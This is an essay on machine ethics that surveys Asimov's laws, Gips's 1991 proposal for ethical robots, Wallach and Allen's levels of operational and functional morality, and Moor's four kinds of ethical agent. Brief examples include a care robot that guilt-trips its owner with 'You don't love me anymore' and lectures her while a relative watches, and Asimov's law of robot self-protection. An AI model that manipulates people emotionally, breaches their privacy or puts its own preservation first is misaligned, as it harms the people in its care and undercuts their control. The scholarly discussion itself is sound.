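# Moral machines and operational morality: whether robots can be given the capacity to make ethical decisions

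## What machine ethics asks

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build ethical decision-making into machines. Researchers also call it machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe one of its standard cases, in which a driverless train runs out of control towards a fork, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. They ask whether we would want the control system to take account of who is on each track. The driverless trains already common at airports in 2006 could not do this, and Allen and colleagues call them "ethically oblivious".

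The case comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967, in which the driver of a runaway tram must choose between killing five people and killing one. The philosopher Vincent Müller, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, doubts that any driver or self-driving car will ever have to solve such a problem. He is probably right, but this counts against the example more than against the field, because machines already make smaller choices that affect people. Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California and found on arrival that a petrol pump rejected his credit card. The card company's computer had flagged a purchase nearly 2,000 miles from home as suspicious, and a person on the telephone had to lift the flag. No one was hurt, but Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated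 medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation in the same way.

### Three questions that look like one

The question of whether a robot can make ethical decisions combines separate questions about whether it can act ethically, whether it can assess a situation in ethical terms, and whether it counts as an agent. A person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

The question about conduct is whether designers can make a robot's behaviour meet ethical standards. For simple machines, they clearly can. A cash machine has to pay the right customer, limit the damage if it pays the wrong one, and keep the customer's affairs private. Anderson and Anderson point out in their 2011 edited collection, *Machine Ethics*, that its designers can anticipate the actions open to it and build in the safeguards. The machine therefore does not have to weigh ethical considerations itself.

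A harder question is whether a robot can itself assess what matters morally in a situation and choose accordingly. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a small mobile robot for elderly people that did little more than set and give reminders. The robot asked a woman to show it her empty pillbox and then lectured her on taking her medicine, while a relative watched over the internet, perhaps without her knowledge. It also promised to tell her when her favourite programme was on. The Andersons thought the robot failed to respect a competent adult and probably breached her privacy. They also thought its promise might one day conflict with a more important duty, and they saw no sign that the robot could tell when. A more capable robot in the same home would meet situations that its designers had not foreseen. If it could take moral considerations into account in those situations,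 it would be what the literature calls an artificial moral agent. The term does not by itself imply that the robot is conscious or can be blamed, though some philosophers use it in a stronger sense.

Even a robot that assessed situations well might not be a moral agent in the way a normal adult is, someone who acts on moral reasons and whom others can hold responsible. Philosophers and lawyers often reserve that standing for sentient beings with free will. Allen and colleagues postponed the question because, although they disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, they agreed that they could work on acceptable behaviour whatever the answer. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor hopes for robots that, at least in limited situations, act from ethical principles as well as in accordance with them. He thinks the field can make progress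 before it settles the question of full moral agency.

Acceptable behavior, moral assessment and moral agency do not always occur together. A cash machine behaves acceptably without assessing anything, and human adults often behave badly even though they are full moral agents. A robot's good record is therefore evidence about its conduct, but concluding from it that the robot makes moral assessments or is a moral agent requires a further argument.

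### Ethics for machines and ethics for people

Machine ethics is about the behaviour of machines themselves. It is younger than computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers, including hacking, privacy and the ownership of software. In computer ethics, the machine is a tool, and a human is always responsible for using it properly. A related line of work aims to make engineers aware of the values they unintentionally build into their products. Allen and colleagues welcome that work but think it is not enough, because engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation, even when they are aware of their own assumptions.

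The reminder robot shows how closely the two subjects are related. When its owner had guests and told it to go away, it answered "You don't love me anymore" and slunk off. Whether a company should sell lonely people a machine that talks like this is a question for the company and its regulators. Machine ethics deals with the robot's own decisions, such as whether to alert a daughter when her mother refuses a pill. People are still involved in those decisions, since somebody chose the principles or the training that the robot runs on.

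### Robots, autonomy and the ethical theories

Müller defines a robot as a physical machine that senses its surroundings and exerts force on them, for instance through a gripper or a turning wheel. Self-driving cars are robots by this definition, and only a tiny share of robots look human. Most industrial robots follow a fixed script with very little sensing. Writers on machine ethics often use the word more loosely. Moor, for example, also counts software agents as robots.

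Engineers use "autonomy" in a different sense from philosophers. Anderson and Anderson call a machine autonomous if, once people have designed it, it can carry out a substantial part of its behaviour without human intervention. Their example is the Roomba, which moves around a room by itself, unlike a vacuum cleaner that someone has to push. A machine can be more or less autonomous in this sense, and it need not have free will or choose its own values.

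Ethical theories matter because a programmer who wants a robot to decide well has to start from some account of what a good decision is. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) sorted these theories into families that later researchers have also used.

Consequentialists hold that the best action is the one with the best results. The best-known version is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham proposed in the late eighteenth century. A utilitarian adds up the pleasure and pain each action would bring, counting everyone equally, and picks the action with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In the runaway train case, the five workers would ordinarily outweigh the child, though the sum would also include the years of life the child stands to lose.

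Deontologists hold that some actions are right or wrong regardless of their consequences. The Ten Commandments are an old example of a list of rules of this kind. Immanuel Kant instead offered a single test, that you should act only on a principle you could at the same time want everyone to follow. A lying promise fails this test because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them. In the train case, a deontologist would ask whether steering the train towards the child breaks a rule against killing, and might leave the points alone even though five people would die.

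Virtue ethics goes back to Plato and Aristotle and begins with character, or what sort of person to be. Right actions are supposed to follow from being wise, courageous, temperate and just. Aristotle thought that people acquire moral virtues by practice, much as they acquire habits. Virtue ethics offers no formula for deciding what to do about the train, which makes it awkward to write into software.

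Work throughout the field also draws on the idea of prima facie duties, which the philosopher W. D. Ross described in 1930. These duties hold unless a weightier duty overrides them in a particular case. Suppose a robot makes a promise and then finds that keeping it would cause someone pain. On Ross's view, both the promise and the pain count, and the right action depends on which duty is weightier in that case. Engineers make a similar distinction between hard constraints, which a program may never violate, and soft constraints, which it may relax for the sake of other goals. Ross gave no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties, so a programmer has to supply something in place of the judgement a person could use.

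### From Asimov's laws to a research programme

The idea of giving robots rules of conduct reached a wide public through fiction. Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, recounts how Isaac Asimov, a 20-year-old science fiction fan in 1940, had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators. Asimov preferred to imagine robots as products of engineering, with safeguards in their brains from the start. The safeguards appeared as the Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" in March 1942. Lightly paraphrased, they are:

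1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

Each law gives way to the ones above it, and Asimov went on to write stories about conflicts that this ranking fails to settle.

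Waldrop's *AI Magazine* article also seems to have given the field its name. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the first use of "machine ethics" to it. Four years after the article, James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, told a workshop in Florida that Asimov's laws were "laws for slaves", and asked which ethical theory could guide a robot that behaved more like an equal. Hardly anyone had tried to build such a system. Gips mentions that another paper at the workshop, by Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford, described the first actual computer system of this kind he had heard of.

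Machine ethics made little progress in the 1990s. Peter Danielson's 1992 book *Artificial Morality* put "virtuous robots" into simulated games. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which examined whether a computer could calculate what moral theories require. They saw a serious obstacle for any theory that counts consequences, since the consequences of an action have essentially no end. They also considered a test in which an interrogator would read descriptions of what a human and a machine had done in morally significant situations, with every clue to their identity removed. The machine would fail if the interrogator could identify it more often than chance. They acknowledged that resembling a human being may be too low a standard.

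Machine ethics became an organised field in 2005, when AAAI, the American association of AI researchers, held a symposium on it. The organisers wrote that until then only human beings had engaged in ethical reasoning, and that the time had come to add an ethical dimension to at least some machines. There was no agreed method. AAAI (2005) lists a plan for a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, an attempt to mechanise deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), and several critiques of the whole idea. Other contributors presented a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions and a program that learned to apply prima facie duties to informed consent.

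Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, were among the symposium's editors. In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) recall that most people at the turn of the century thought the subject was science fiction. The Andersons therefore set out to give evidence for modest claims: that machines well short of full autonomy already behave in ways that raise ethical concerns, that a computer can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what an autonomous system does.

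Two books then shaped the programme. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) distinguished operational morality, which designers fix in advance, from functional morality, a machine's own capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations. The Andersons' *Machine Ethics* followed in 2011, and its contributors disagreed even about the goal. Susan Leigh Anderson wanted machines that follow ethical principles of their own, while some others were uneasy about letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

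### Müller's doubt

Müller suspects that the term "machine ethics" has no single consistent meaning. The Andersons once defined it as making sure that machines behave acceptably towards people and perhaps towards other machines. Müller observes that this might include mere product safety, but we don't say that a product has an ethics because it is safe. Other writers ask for much more, such as reasoning that weighs the values of different groups and can explain itself, or machines that bear responsibility for what they do. Müller worries that these stronger definitions may not apply to any machine, at least for now. In a shorter survey, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) gives these doubts as the reason for not discussing machine ethics separately. AI4Europe (2021), an online platform for AI research, published the blunter criticism that the field rests on a confusion about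 what machines are, and that a "real" machine ethics would address their designers and users.

The dilemma is a problem for anyone who moves directly from good conduct to full agency. It has less force against the question of assessment. Allen and colleagues grant that an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire. But that does not help the person it injures, and a system meant to keep harm low has to recognize possible harms and take them into account when choosing between its options. This requires more of a machine than ordinary product safety does, but less than responsibility would. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins remain unpersuaded that such a machine should be called "moral", and want its advocates to say what makes it more than safe. The dispute is partly about that word, but whether anyone can build the machine is an engineering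 question that does not depend on what it is called.

### The programme in 2026

By 2021 the Andersons thought their programme more relevant than ever, but they were newly worried about deep learning. They could not see how to guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn how to behave from data nobody has vetted, in ways nobody can readily inspect.

Much of the recent work concerns such systems, namely large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes two chatbots that researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one deontological and one utilitarian. The researchers checked that each chatbot reliably answered in line with its theory, then had people converse with the chatbots and used 20 moral dilemmas to measure changes in those people's leanings towards either theory. In 1991 Gips could only speculate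 about a program that reasons along the lines of one ethical theory. Answering in line with a theory in conversation is still far from acting on it in a hospital or on a railway.

Testing the moral abilities of models has become a research subject of its own. A common method gives a model a moral scenario and scores the action it picks. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) criticises this method because a right verdict does not show that the model can reason its way to one, and proposes a formal account of what an "artificial moral assistant" should be able to do. This matters in practice because, in some studies, people rated models' moral answers as more thoughtful or trustworthy than those of human beings. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) cites a paper by Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar, from AAAI's 2026 conference, on evaluating the moral competence of language models "beyond verdicts".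 Twenty-one years after the symposium, researchers can easily get moral verdicts from a machine, and the dispute is now about whether the machine makes any moral assessment to reach them.

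## Gips's 1991 proposal for an ethical robot

Gips wrote "Towards the Ethical Robot" for a workshop on android epistemology, the study of what possible machines could know, believe and want, and how they could act on it. He begins by asking what top-level instructions mobile robots should have if they are going to range freely.

### Laws for slaves

Gips dismisses Asimov's Three Laws, the best-known answer, in a few lines because he wants robots that behave "more like equals, more like ethical people", and he does not think laws for slaves can produce them. LaChat (1986) had already developed this objection in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, which Gips does not cite.

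LaChat, an ethicist at a Methodist theological school in Ohio, imagined a machine intelligent enough to count as a person and asked what the United Nations' declaration of human rights would imply for it. Article 4 forbids slavery, and the Second Law, which makes a robot obey human orders, appears to contradict it. He also criticized the other two laws. The First Law combines a duty not to injure people with a duty to prevent harm to them, and these conflict whenever a robot can protect one person only by injuring another. The Third Law gives the robot a right to defend itself but makes that right subordinate to the first two laws. The Andersons' article in Scientific American cites Asimov's 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. The Second Law requires it to obey, and it cannot resist without harming them.

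The weight of the slavery objection depends on the robot. Giving orders to a cash machine does not wrong it, but Petersen, in the collection *Robot Ethics*, reports the view that robot service would be a new form of slavery if robots came to matter ethically as much as people do. Petersen thinks artificial people are possible but takes a different position on their service. Clarke observes that Asimov's laws appear to keep robots under human dominion, which many owners would consider an advantage. The objection still has some force when a robot has no moral standing, because a robot that mainly obeys takes its ethics from whoever gives the orders. The First Law would stop it from injuring people, but perhaps not from lying or cheating on command.

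### A robot that adds up consequences

If the robot is to behave like an ethical person, the programmer needs an account of how ethical people behave, and Gips turns to the philosophers for one. He starts with consequentialism. A robot that reasons in this way needs four parts:

1. a representation of how things stand now;
2. a procedure for listing what it could do next;
3. a model that forecasts the outcome of each option;
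4. a scale for judging how good each outcome would be.

When a care robot's owner refuses a pill, the robot has to register the refusal, list its options, predict how each would turn out and choose the best. The options might include asking again, telephoning her daughter or letting the matter drop. Gips concedes that prediction is extremely difficult, but he locates the "ethical" component in the fourth step, choosing the best option. That seems right, since a robot built for burglary would also need the first three.

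For the fourth part he gives a general formula. The value of a situation is

Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ measures the pleasure, happiness or other good that person i would have in that situation, and wᵢ is the weight the robot gives to that person. The robot multiplies each person's good by the weight, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Utilitarians give everyone the same weight. An ethical egoist has a weight of 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, which, Gips remarks, "eases the calculations, but doesn't make for a pleasant fellow". An ethical altruist does the reverse, with 0 for himself and a positive weight for everyone else.

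An invented case shows how much the choice of action depends on the weights. Person 1 is the agent, and person 3 starts out the worst off of the three people. Action A would give them 6, 6 and 0 units of well-being, and action B would give them 3, 3 and 5.

| Weighting | Weights for persons 1, 2, 3 | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 11 | A |
| Double for the worst off | 1, 1, 2 | 12 | 16 | B |
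| Egoist | 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Altruist | 0, 1, 1 | 6 | 8 | B |

The facts and predictions are the same in every row, so four robots with equally good sensors and foresight would still split two against two. They would disagree only about whose good matters and how much.

The second row gives more weight to people who are currently less well off. This is one remedy for a common objection to utilitarianism, that it can increase total happiness at the expense of a few unlucky people. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Introduction*, the opening to a part of their collection, present this as Gips's own proposal, but in his paper it is one of several schemes, and he does not choose between them. He also mentions that most people seem to give extra weight to those they know, since few would sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country. A programmer could copy that preference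 into a robot just as easily. The formula is a good way to state a moral position, but it doesn't help in choosing one because it works with any weights.

Even with the weights settled, the programmer has to decide what p measures. Bentham counted pleasure and pain, while others have preferred happiness or well-being. The numbers also have to be comparable between people, or adding them is meaningless. Gips regards this as a tremendous problem for consequentialist robots, however scientific the approach looks at first. LaChat had raised the same difficulty about the calculating robots of science fiction, which he thought were generally utilitarians. He recalled Bentham's long struggle with whether push-pin, a children's game, is as good as poetry. In the example, equal weights favour A by a single point. If B would in fact give person 3 a well-being of 7 instead of 5, B's total is higher,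 at 13 to 12, so a modest measurement error can reverse the choice.

Gips also asks who should be counted in the sum. He points out that the idea of a person has changed over time, and asks whether it includes women, strangers, people of other countries, races and religions, people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. The question about robots bears directly on the example, because person 1 is the agent, and here the agent is a machine. If the robot has no well-being of its own, its 6 under A and its 3 under B should not be in the table. With equal weights for the two remaining people, B then wins by 8 to 6. If person 3 is left out instead, as a slave or a foreigner might once have been, A wins by 12 to 6. Choosing whom to count is the largest moral decision in the program, even if the programmer thinks of it as a technical detail about the input.

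### Ten rules and their exceptions

Gips sees more hope in deontological theories, though he doubts that Kant's test would be easy to put into a reasoning system. He prefers the ten moral rules in the philosopher Bernard Gert's 1988 book *Morality*. The first five forbid killing, causing pain, disabling people, depriving them of freedom and depriving them of pleasure. The other five are not to deceive, to keep your promises, not to cheat, to obey the law and to do your duty.

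As a code for robots, the list differs usefully from Asimov's because it has no general rule of obedience to human beings and no fixed ranking. But it relies heavily on information outside the list. "Obey the law" brings in an entire legal code, and "do your duty" has no meaning until someone tells the robot what its job involves. A robot nurse and a robot prison guard could follow the same ten rules and behave very differently.

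The main problem is that rules conflict, and Gips borrows Ross's idea of prima facie duties to deal with this. LaChat had also suggested Ross's duties as rules for a robot and compared them to a periodic table of the moral life. Ross gives some guidance about their order, since he treats the duty not to harm as more stringent than the duty to do good, even before considering the particular case. Beyond that, he quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision "rests with the perception". This may be enough for a person with good judgement, but it doesn't give a programmer a rule to implement.

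Gert offers a test for when a rule may be broken. Everyone must obey the rule unless an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing people to break it, and anyone who breaks it without meeting that condition may be punished. Suppose an intruder asks a household robot where its owner is hiding. The robot has a rule against deceiving, but an impartial person could surely recommend that anybody in this position be allowed to lie. The test gives a sensible answer here because a human reader can judge what an impartial person would advocate. A robot would need a working model of what such a person would advocate, which is close to the moral judgement that the ten rules were supposed to provide. Gips thinks the test "seems reasonable but tough to implement", and he sees this as the chief difficulty with the deontological approach.

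He also notes that philosophers disagree about whether some conflicts have no solution, as when a person is obliged to do each of two things but cannot do both. This matters to an engineer because a program that searches for an action that breaks no rule may find none and still have to do something. LaChat recalls that Asimov's robots run in circles when their rules conflict.

Some utilitarians would see the choice between the first two robots as less fundamental than it appears, because they regard moral rules as shortcuts that approximate the utilitarian sum. If they are right, Gert's list is a simpler substitute for a calculation that no robot can carry out in full, and the robot should break a rule whenever it can see that doing so would do more good. Deontologists deny this, and Gips illustrates their view with the Ten Commandments, which do not permit adultery even if it would produce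 a greater balance of pleasure over pain. The two camps could therefore give a robot the same ten rules and still disagree about when it may break them.

### Training a character

Authorities on virtue ethics, the third family, disagree about what the virtues are. The Greeks had four cardinal virtues and Aquinas had seven, while Schopenhauer listed only benevolence and justice. Gips is more interested in how people acquire virtues. Aristotle thought that a teacher could pass on intellectual virtues directly, but that people acquired moral virtues only through practice.

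This reminded Gips of connectionism, the branch of AI that trains networks of simple connected units. Connectionists and Aristotle both emphasise perception over symbols, and training over the teaching of abstract theory. He refers readers to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had described moral knowledge in terms of neural networks in 1989. The match is suggestive, but Gips does not say what examples the network would train on, or how anyone would tell that it had become brave rather than reckless. The one difficulty he raises is that modern writers often turn virtues back into rules for action, so that people are asked to act courageously instead of being courageous. A programmer short of time would probably do the same and build another rule-based robot.

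### Saints and advisers

Utilitarianism is very demanding. Someone about to eat in a restaurant should consider whether the money would do more good feeding starving children, and someone about to see a film should stay home and give the ticket money to a charity that inoculates newborns. Critics say humans could not live this way full-time. Gips replies that a robot could, and that it might live flawlessly as what philosophers call a moral saint. He suggests that a government or a rich philanthropist could build thousands of such robots to help people. But he wonders whether we would like the consequences, and cites the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions.

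Thousands of robots with the same weights would make the same mistake everywhere at once, so they could do far more damage than one misguided saint. LaChat had already asked whether a duty to prevent harm would send every robot to Pakistan, and how long a robot should spend calculating before it acts. He was also uneasy about compulsory heroism, and asked whether we really want to make our robots "all little Christs". We praise a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save his comrades, but we would not blame one who held back. Asimov's Third Law does not distinguish between heroism and duty in this way.

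The saint also fits badly with Gips's initial demand for equals. A robot built to give its own good no weight resembles the altruist in the table and is always at everyone's service. If it is a person, its condition is harsher than that of Asimov's robots, which could protect themselves when no human being was at risk and no order prevented it. A robot that is not a person gives up nothing by helping others, so it is a saint only in a figurative sense.

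Gips briefly suggests a more modest alternative, that a robot able to reason ethically might serve best as an adviser, telling people which action would be best and why. Such a machine would still need a theory, weights and predictions, but a person would decide whether to act on its advice and could reject a recommendation that rested on a bad reason. LaChat had considered a similar role for machines, that of moral judge. On one philosophical account, the ideal judge knows all the relevant facts, can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels, has no bias, and is free of disturbing passions. A machine might do better than a human being at knowing the facts and staying impartial and calm. It is doubtful whether a machine could imagine how people feel, though LaChat saw no reason in principle why one never could.

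### What programming might teach

Gips's last argument is that people would gain from trying to build ethical robots, whether or not the robots ever worked. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that a person does not really understand something until he can teach it to a computer. Philosophers have proposed many ethical systems, but these turn out to be too vague when someone tries to program them. Gips hopes that trying to program them will expose their assumptions, and perhaps help us learn to behave better ourselves.

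Waldrop had expressed the same hope in 1987, comparing the computer to a mirror because people would have to explain their ideas of right and wrong to something that knew nothing about them. Gips adds a doubt about whom to consult. Builders of expert systems, the programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, usually start by questioning a specialist. He asks whether one of them should follow Mother Teresa around and ask her why she does what she does. A case described by LaChat gives the idea some support. A programmer worked with a leading medical diagnostician who regarded his own method as irreducible intuition, but who was able, after much prodding, to break it down into logical steps. Nobody knows in advance whether a saint's reasons could be broken down in the same way.

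The claim about understanding is partly persuasive. The formula alone shows that "do the most good" is incomplete as an instruction, because it doesn't specify whom to count, how to weight each person or how to measure the good. But a programmer can fill those gaps with any numbers that make the program run, and will learn little about ethics that way. Gips presents the idea that people would behave better only as a hope, and gives no evidence for it.

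### What became of the proposal

Gips built nothing and said he meant to raise questions. He asked which ethical theories could serve as the basis for programs, whether anyone could ever call a robot ethical, and whether people can learn about their own ethics by trying to program it. He credited two other papers at the workshop with the first steps in the new field. Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford's "A Conscience for Pinocchio", the only one of the three papers with a working program, described a computer model that drew on psychological studies of ethics. Umar Khan's "The Ethics of Autonomous Learning Systems" offered ideas for designing and implementing ethical systems. The book *Android epistemology* (1995), named after the workshop's subject, includes the papers by Gips and Khan, but its table of contents does not list "A Conscience for Pinocchio".

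Opinions differ on how much Gips influenced machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson reprinted his paper in 2011 and called it "seminal". *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems* (Winfield et al., 2019) dates the earliest works in the field to less than twenty years before its own publication and does not list him among the founders. Gips was early, but that does not show that later researchers started from his paper. Some did use it, for instance Reducing Suffering's *machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, which cites him for the point that most value systems are too imprecise to program.

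Researchers later tried all three of Gips's routes. AAAI's 2005 symposium included a plan for a utilitarian robot, and Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) describes a working one that a philosopher was willing to call ethical in a limited, consequentialist sense. Not all researchers shared Gips's preference for rules over consequences. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) finds that most systems have used one or the other, and suggests that this may be because computers can easily follow rules or calculate the best consequence. Computers can easily do the arithmetic, but the difficulties Gips described come earlier, in obtaining the numbers and deciding on the exceptions to the rules.

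Virtue ethics took the longest to gain followers. Akrout and Steinbauer (2020), in *Machine Ethics: The Creation of a Virtuous Machine*, complained that researchers still concentrated on outcomes and actions and dismissed virtue ethics. They added that systems with predefined principles become unmanageable in complicated settings such as self-driving cars. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) had already proposed virtue ethics as the inspiration for moral machines. By then, neural networks were far more powerful than in 1991.

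Gips gave the adviser only one sentence, but anyone with a language model can now try a version of it. Researchers have built deontological and utilitarian chatbots on GPT-4o that are close to what he had in mind. These chatbots influenced people's moral leanings, but that does not show whether their advice was good.

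## Operational morality, functional morality and full moral agency

Every robot that Gips imagined decides for itself what to do, but most real machines follow decisions their designers have already made. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen describe how designers and machines can divide this decision-making, and they distinguish three levels.

A machine has operational morality when its designers foresee the situations it will face and choose acceptable responses in advance. It has functional morality when the machine itself can assess moral considerations and respond to them, including in situations its designers did not foresee. Full moral agency is the standing of a normal, responsible adult human.

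Wallach had used the phrase "operational morality" since a 2003 paper. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, presents it as a stage that engineers will reach by extending their ordinary concern with safety. If a system is simple and works in a limited context, its designer may be able to list every option it will encounter and program a response for each. The same article uses "functional morality" for what more sophisticated machines will need. The early account described operational machines as already sensitive to moral considerations, while later versions mostly reserve that sensitivity for the functional level.

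The clearest statement of operational morality comes from Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research that draws on Wallach and Allen's book. They write that the actions of an operationally moral robot are "completely in the hands of the designers" and of the people who choose to deploy it. The robot does not evaluate the consequences of its actions, work out which rules apply, or rank conflicting rules. Allen (2010), in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the decisions only "largely" in the designers' hands. Few machines more complicated than a cash machine would be completely in their designers' hands. Lin, Bekey and Abney usefully include the people who deploy the robot, because a machine that is safe where its designers meant it to work can be dangerous somewhere else.

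### Two dimensions

The three levels are regions of a space with two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. A Yale Scientific article that Wallach helped with describes autonomy as what a technology has the power to do, and sensitivity as the inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither, while a normal adult has a great deal of both. Operational morality is the region near the hammer, full moral agency is at the opposite corner, and functional morality is the wide region between them. Allen says that he and Wallach did not intend "hard and fast distinctions", so one machine can be called more functionally moral than another.

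A machine can also advance along one dimension without the other. A program that advises doctors on medical ethics may take account of a patient's wishes and welfare but have no power to act on its advice. Wallach expected the first programs with explicit moral reasoning to be decision aids of this kind. He also expected people to come to rely on them so heavily that the programs would in effect make the decisions, gaining autonomy without any change to the software.

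In his review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter Danielson objects to the book's emphasis on autonomy. Wallach and Allen ask whether a robot is autonomous enough if it calls a person when it detects that it cannot act without harming someone. Danielson replies that whether a robot is autonomous enough to do its job well is a separate question from whether it is autonomous enough to meet a definition. He has a point, since a care robot that fetches a nurse when one is needed gives up some autonomy, and most people would think better of it for that.

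Placing full moral agency in the far corner of the same graph suggests that a machine with enough autonomy and sensitivity would have it. Allen thinks it is an open question whether there is any limit to what machines can do, and says that he and Wallach chose the word "functional" mainly to acknowledge that a machine's capacities may fall short of a person's. But anyone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness or free will can deny that it belongs on the graph, since neither is simply more autonomy or sensitivity. The middle region is easier to accept. Danielson compares the machines there to dogs, which people trust to follow some rules under some temptations, while the owner remains responsible for them.

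### Moor's four kinds

James Moor divided the same territory differently. In Philosophy Now, he lists four kinds of ethical agent, which he had first proposed in 2006.

An ethical-impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. Moor's examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. His examples are cash machines and the cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground. Implicit agents can also have built-in vices, as when a virus makes a computer send spam.

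Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and reach a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can also make such judgements, and they have consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) and free will.

The last three of Moor's kinds roughly match Wallach and Allen's levels. An implicit agent is close to an operationally moral machine, and in a later talk Wallach described functional morality as "explicit moral decision making". Ethical-impact agents have no counterpart in the three levels. Moor can classify a watch by its effects, but Wallach and Allen are interested in how a machine's conduct comes to be acceptable, and a watch has hardly any conduct. Even Wallach blurred the distinction between ethical-impact and implicit agents in the same talk, when he used the camel jockeys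 as his example of implicit agents.

The schemes also differ at the top, where Wallach and Allen have a continuum but Moor's full agents have features that his explicit agents lack. One contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), which answers van Wynsberghe and Robbins, thought that machines were arguably already explicit agents, as narrow AI, and that a "huge gulf" separated them from full agents. Ten years earlier, Moor had considered sophisticated explicit robots still futuristic. Moor and the contributor were probably thinking of machines of very different ability, since neither scheme specifies how much ethical processing is enough.

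The autopilot is the standard disputed case. Moor classes it as an implicit agent because engineers built safe flying into it. Wallach and Allen credit it with some degree of functional morality, despite its low sensitivity to ethical values, because it flies an aircraft in many conditions with little human help. On their graph, a machine can apparently leave the operational region through autonomy alone. This is hard to reconcile with Allen's statement elsewhere that functional morality needs ethical sensitivity in combination with autonomy. An autopilot responds to height, speed and heading. It has no information about who is on board or what a crash would mean to them, and the engineers took account of those things when they set its limits. Moor's classification therefore seems better here.

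Tolmeijer (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, objects that Moor's scheme does not allow technical distinctions between systems and that Moor never defines a moral agent. Tolmeijer also describes Moor's implicit agents as those with no ethics explicitly added to their software, whereas Moor requires ethical considerations in the design. A pocket calculator therefore counts as an implicit agent under Tolmeijer's description but probably not under Moor's.

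### Who did the moral thinking

Under these definitions, a machine's classification depends on who did the moral thinking behind its action, and when. The *Yale Scientific* article discusses the hammer, the thermostat and the care robot. The other classifications in the table come from applying the two schemes.

| Machine | Who did the moral thinking, and when | Wallach and Allen | Moor |
|---|---|---|---|
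| Hammer | The user, at the moment of use | None | Ethical-impact at most |
| Thermostat | The maker and the householder, when they chose the settings | Barely operational | Ethical-impact, or implicit if it has a safety cut-out |
| Lift | Engineers and safety regulators, before anyone built it | Operational | Implicit |
| Care robot with a set reply to refused medicine | Designers, before delivery | Operational | Implicit |
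| Border gun that fires on every entrant | Whoever defined the zone and gave the order, before deployment | Operational in form only | Ethical-impact, perhaps implicit and unethical |
| Program that blocks a bank card | Bank staff when they set the cut-off, then the person on the telephone | Operational | Implicit |
| Robot run by a language model | Writers, trainers and the operator beforehand, and possibly the machine at the time | Disputed | Disputed |

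The sensitivity dimension has to measure whether a machine can pick out what bears on people's interests and use it in choosing. Detecting a fact that happens to matter morally is not enough. A thermostat in a care home does that, since a cold room can kill a frail person, but it would keep an empty warehouse at the same temperature. Wallach calls part of this challenge the "frames problem", which is how a system would know that it is in a morally significant situation.

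Lifts are a good example of operational morality with almost no moral software. Danielson points out that they are in effect robot trains, and that their enclosed vertical tracks prevent trolley problems. Because of this design, engineers did not have to foresee a choice between five workers and a child or program an answer to it.

Foresight is harder than it seems in the case of the care robot. The *Yale Scientific* article treats refused medicine as an operational matter, since designers can anticipate a refusal and program the desired behaviour. In his later talk, Wallach called it a simple problem on one level, but not necessarily a simple one to solve fully. Both descriptions can be correct, because designers can easily foresee that patients will refuse pills, but patients refuse for different reasons. One is confused, another took the pill an hour ago, and a third finds that it makes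 her too dizzy to walk. A robot that gives all three the same reminder has a fixed response to a type of event, and following that reminder could be dangerous for the second patient.

A robot that could tell the three apart and act accordingly would be using functional morality. Allen thinks the sensitivity it needs includes being able to detect how people feel about its actions. If its actions make somebody angry or sad, it should, other things being equal, re-evaluate them. But it should not simply do whatever makes people happy, since a reminder that a patient badly needs may annoy her.

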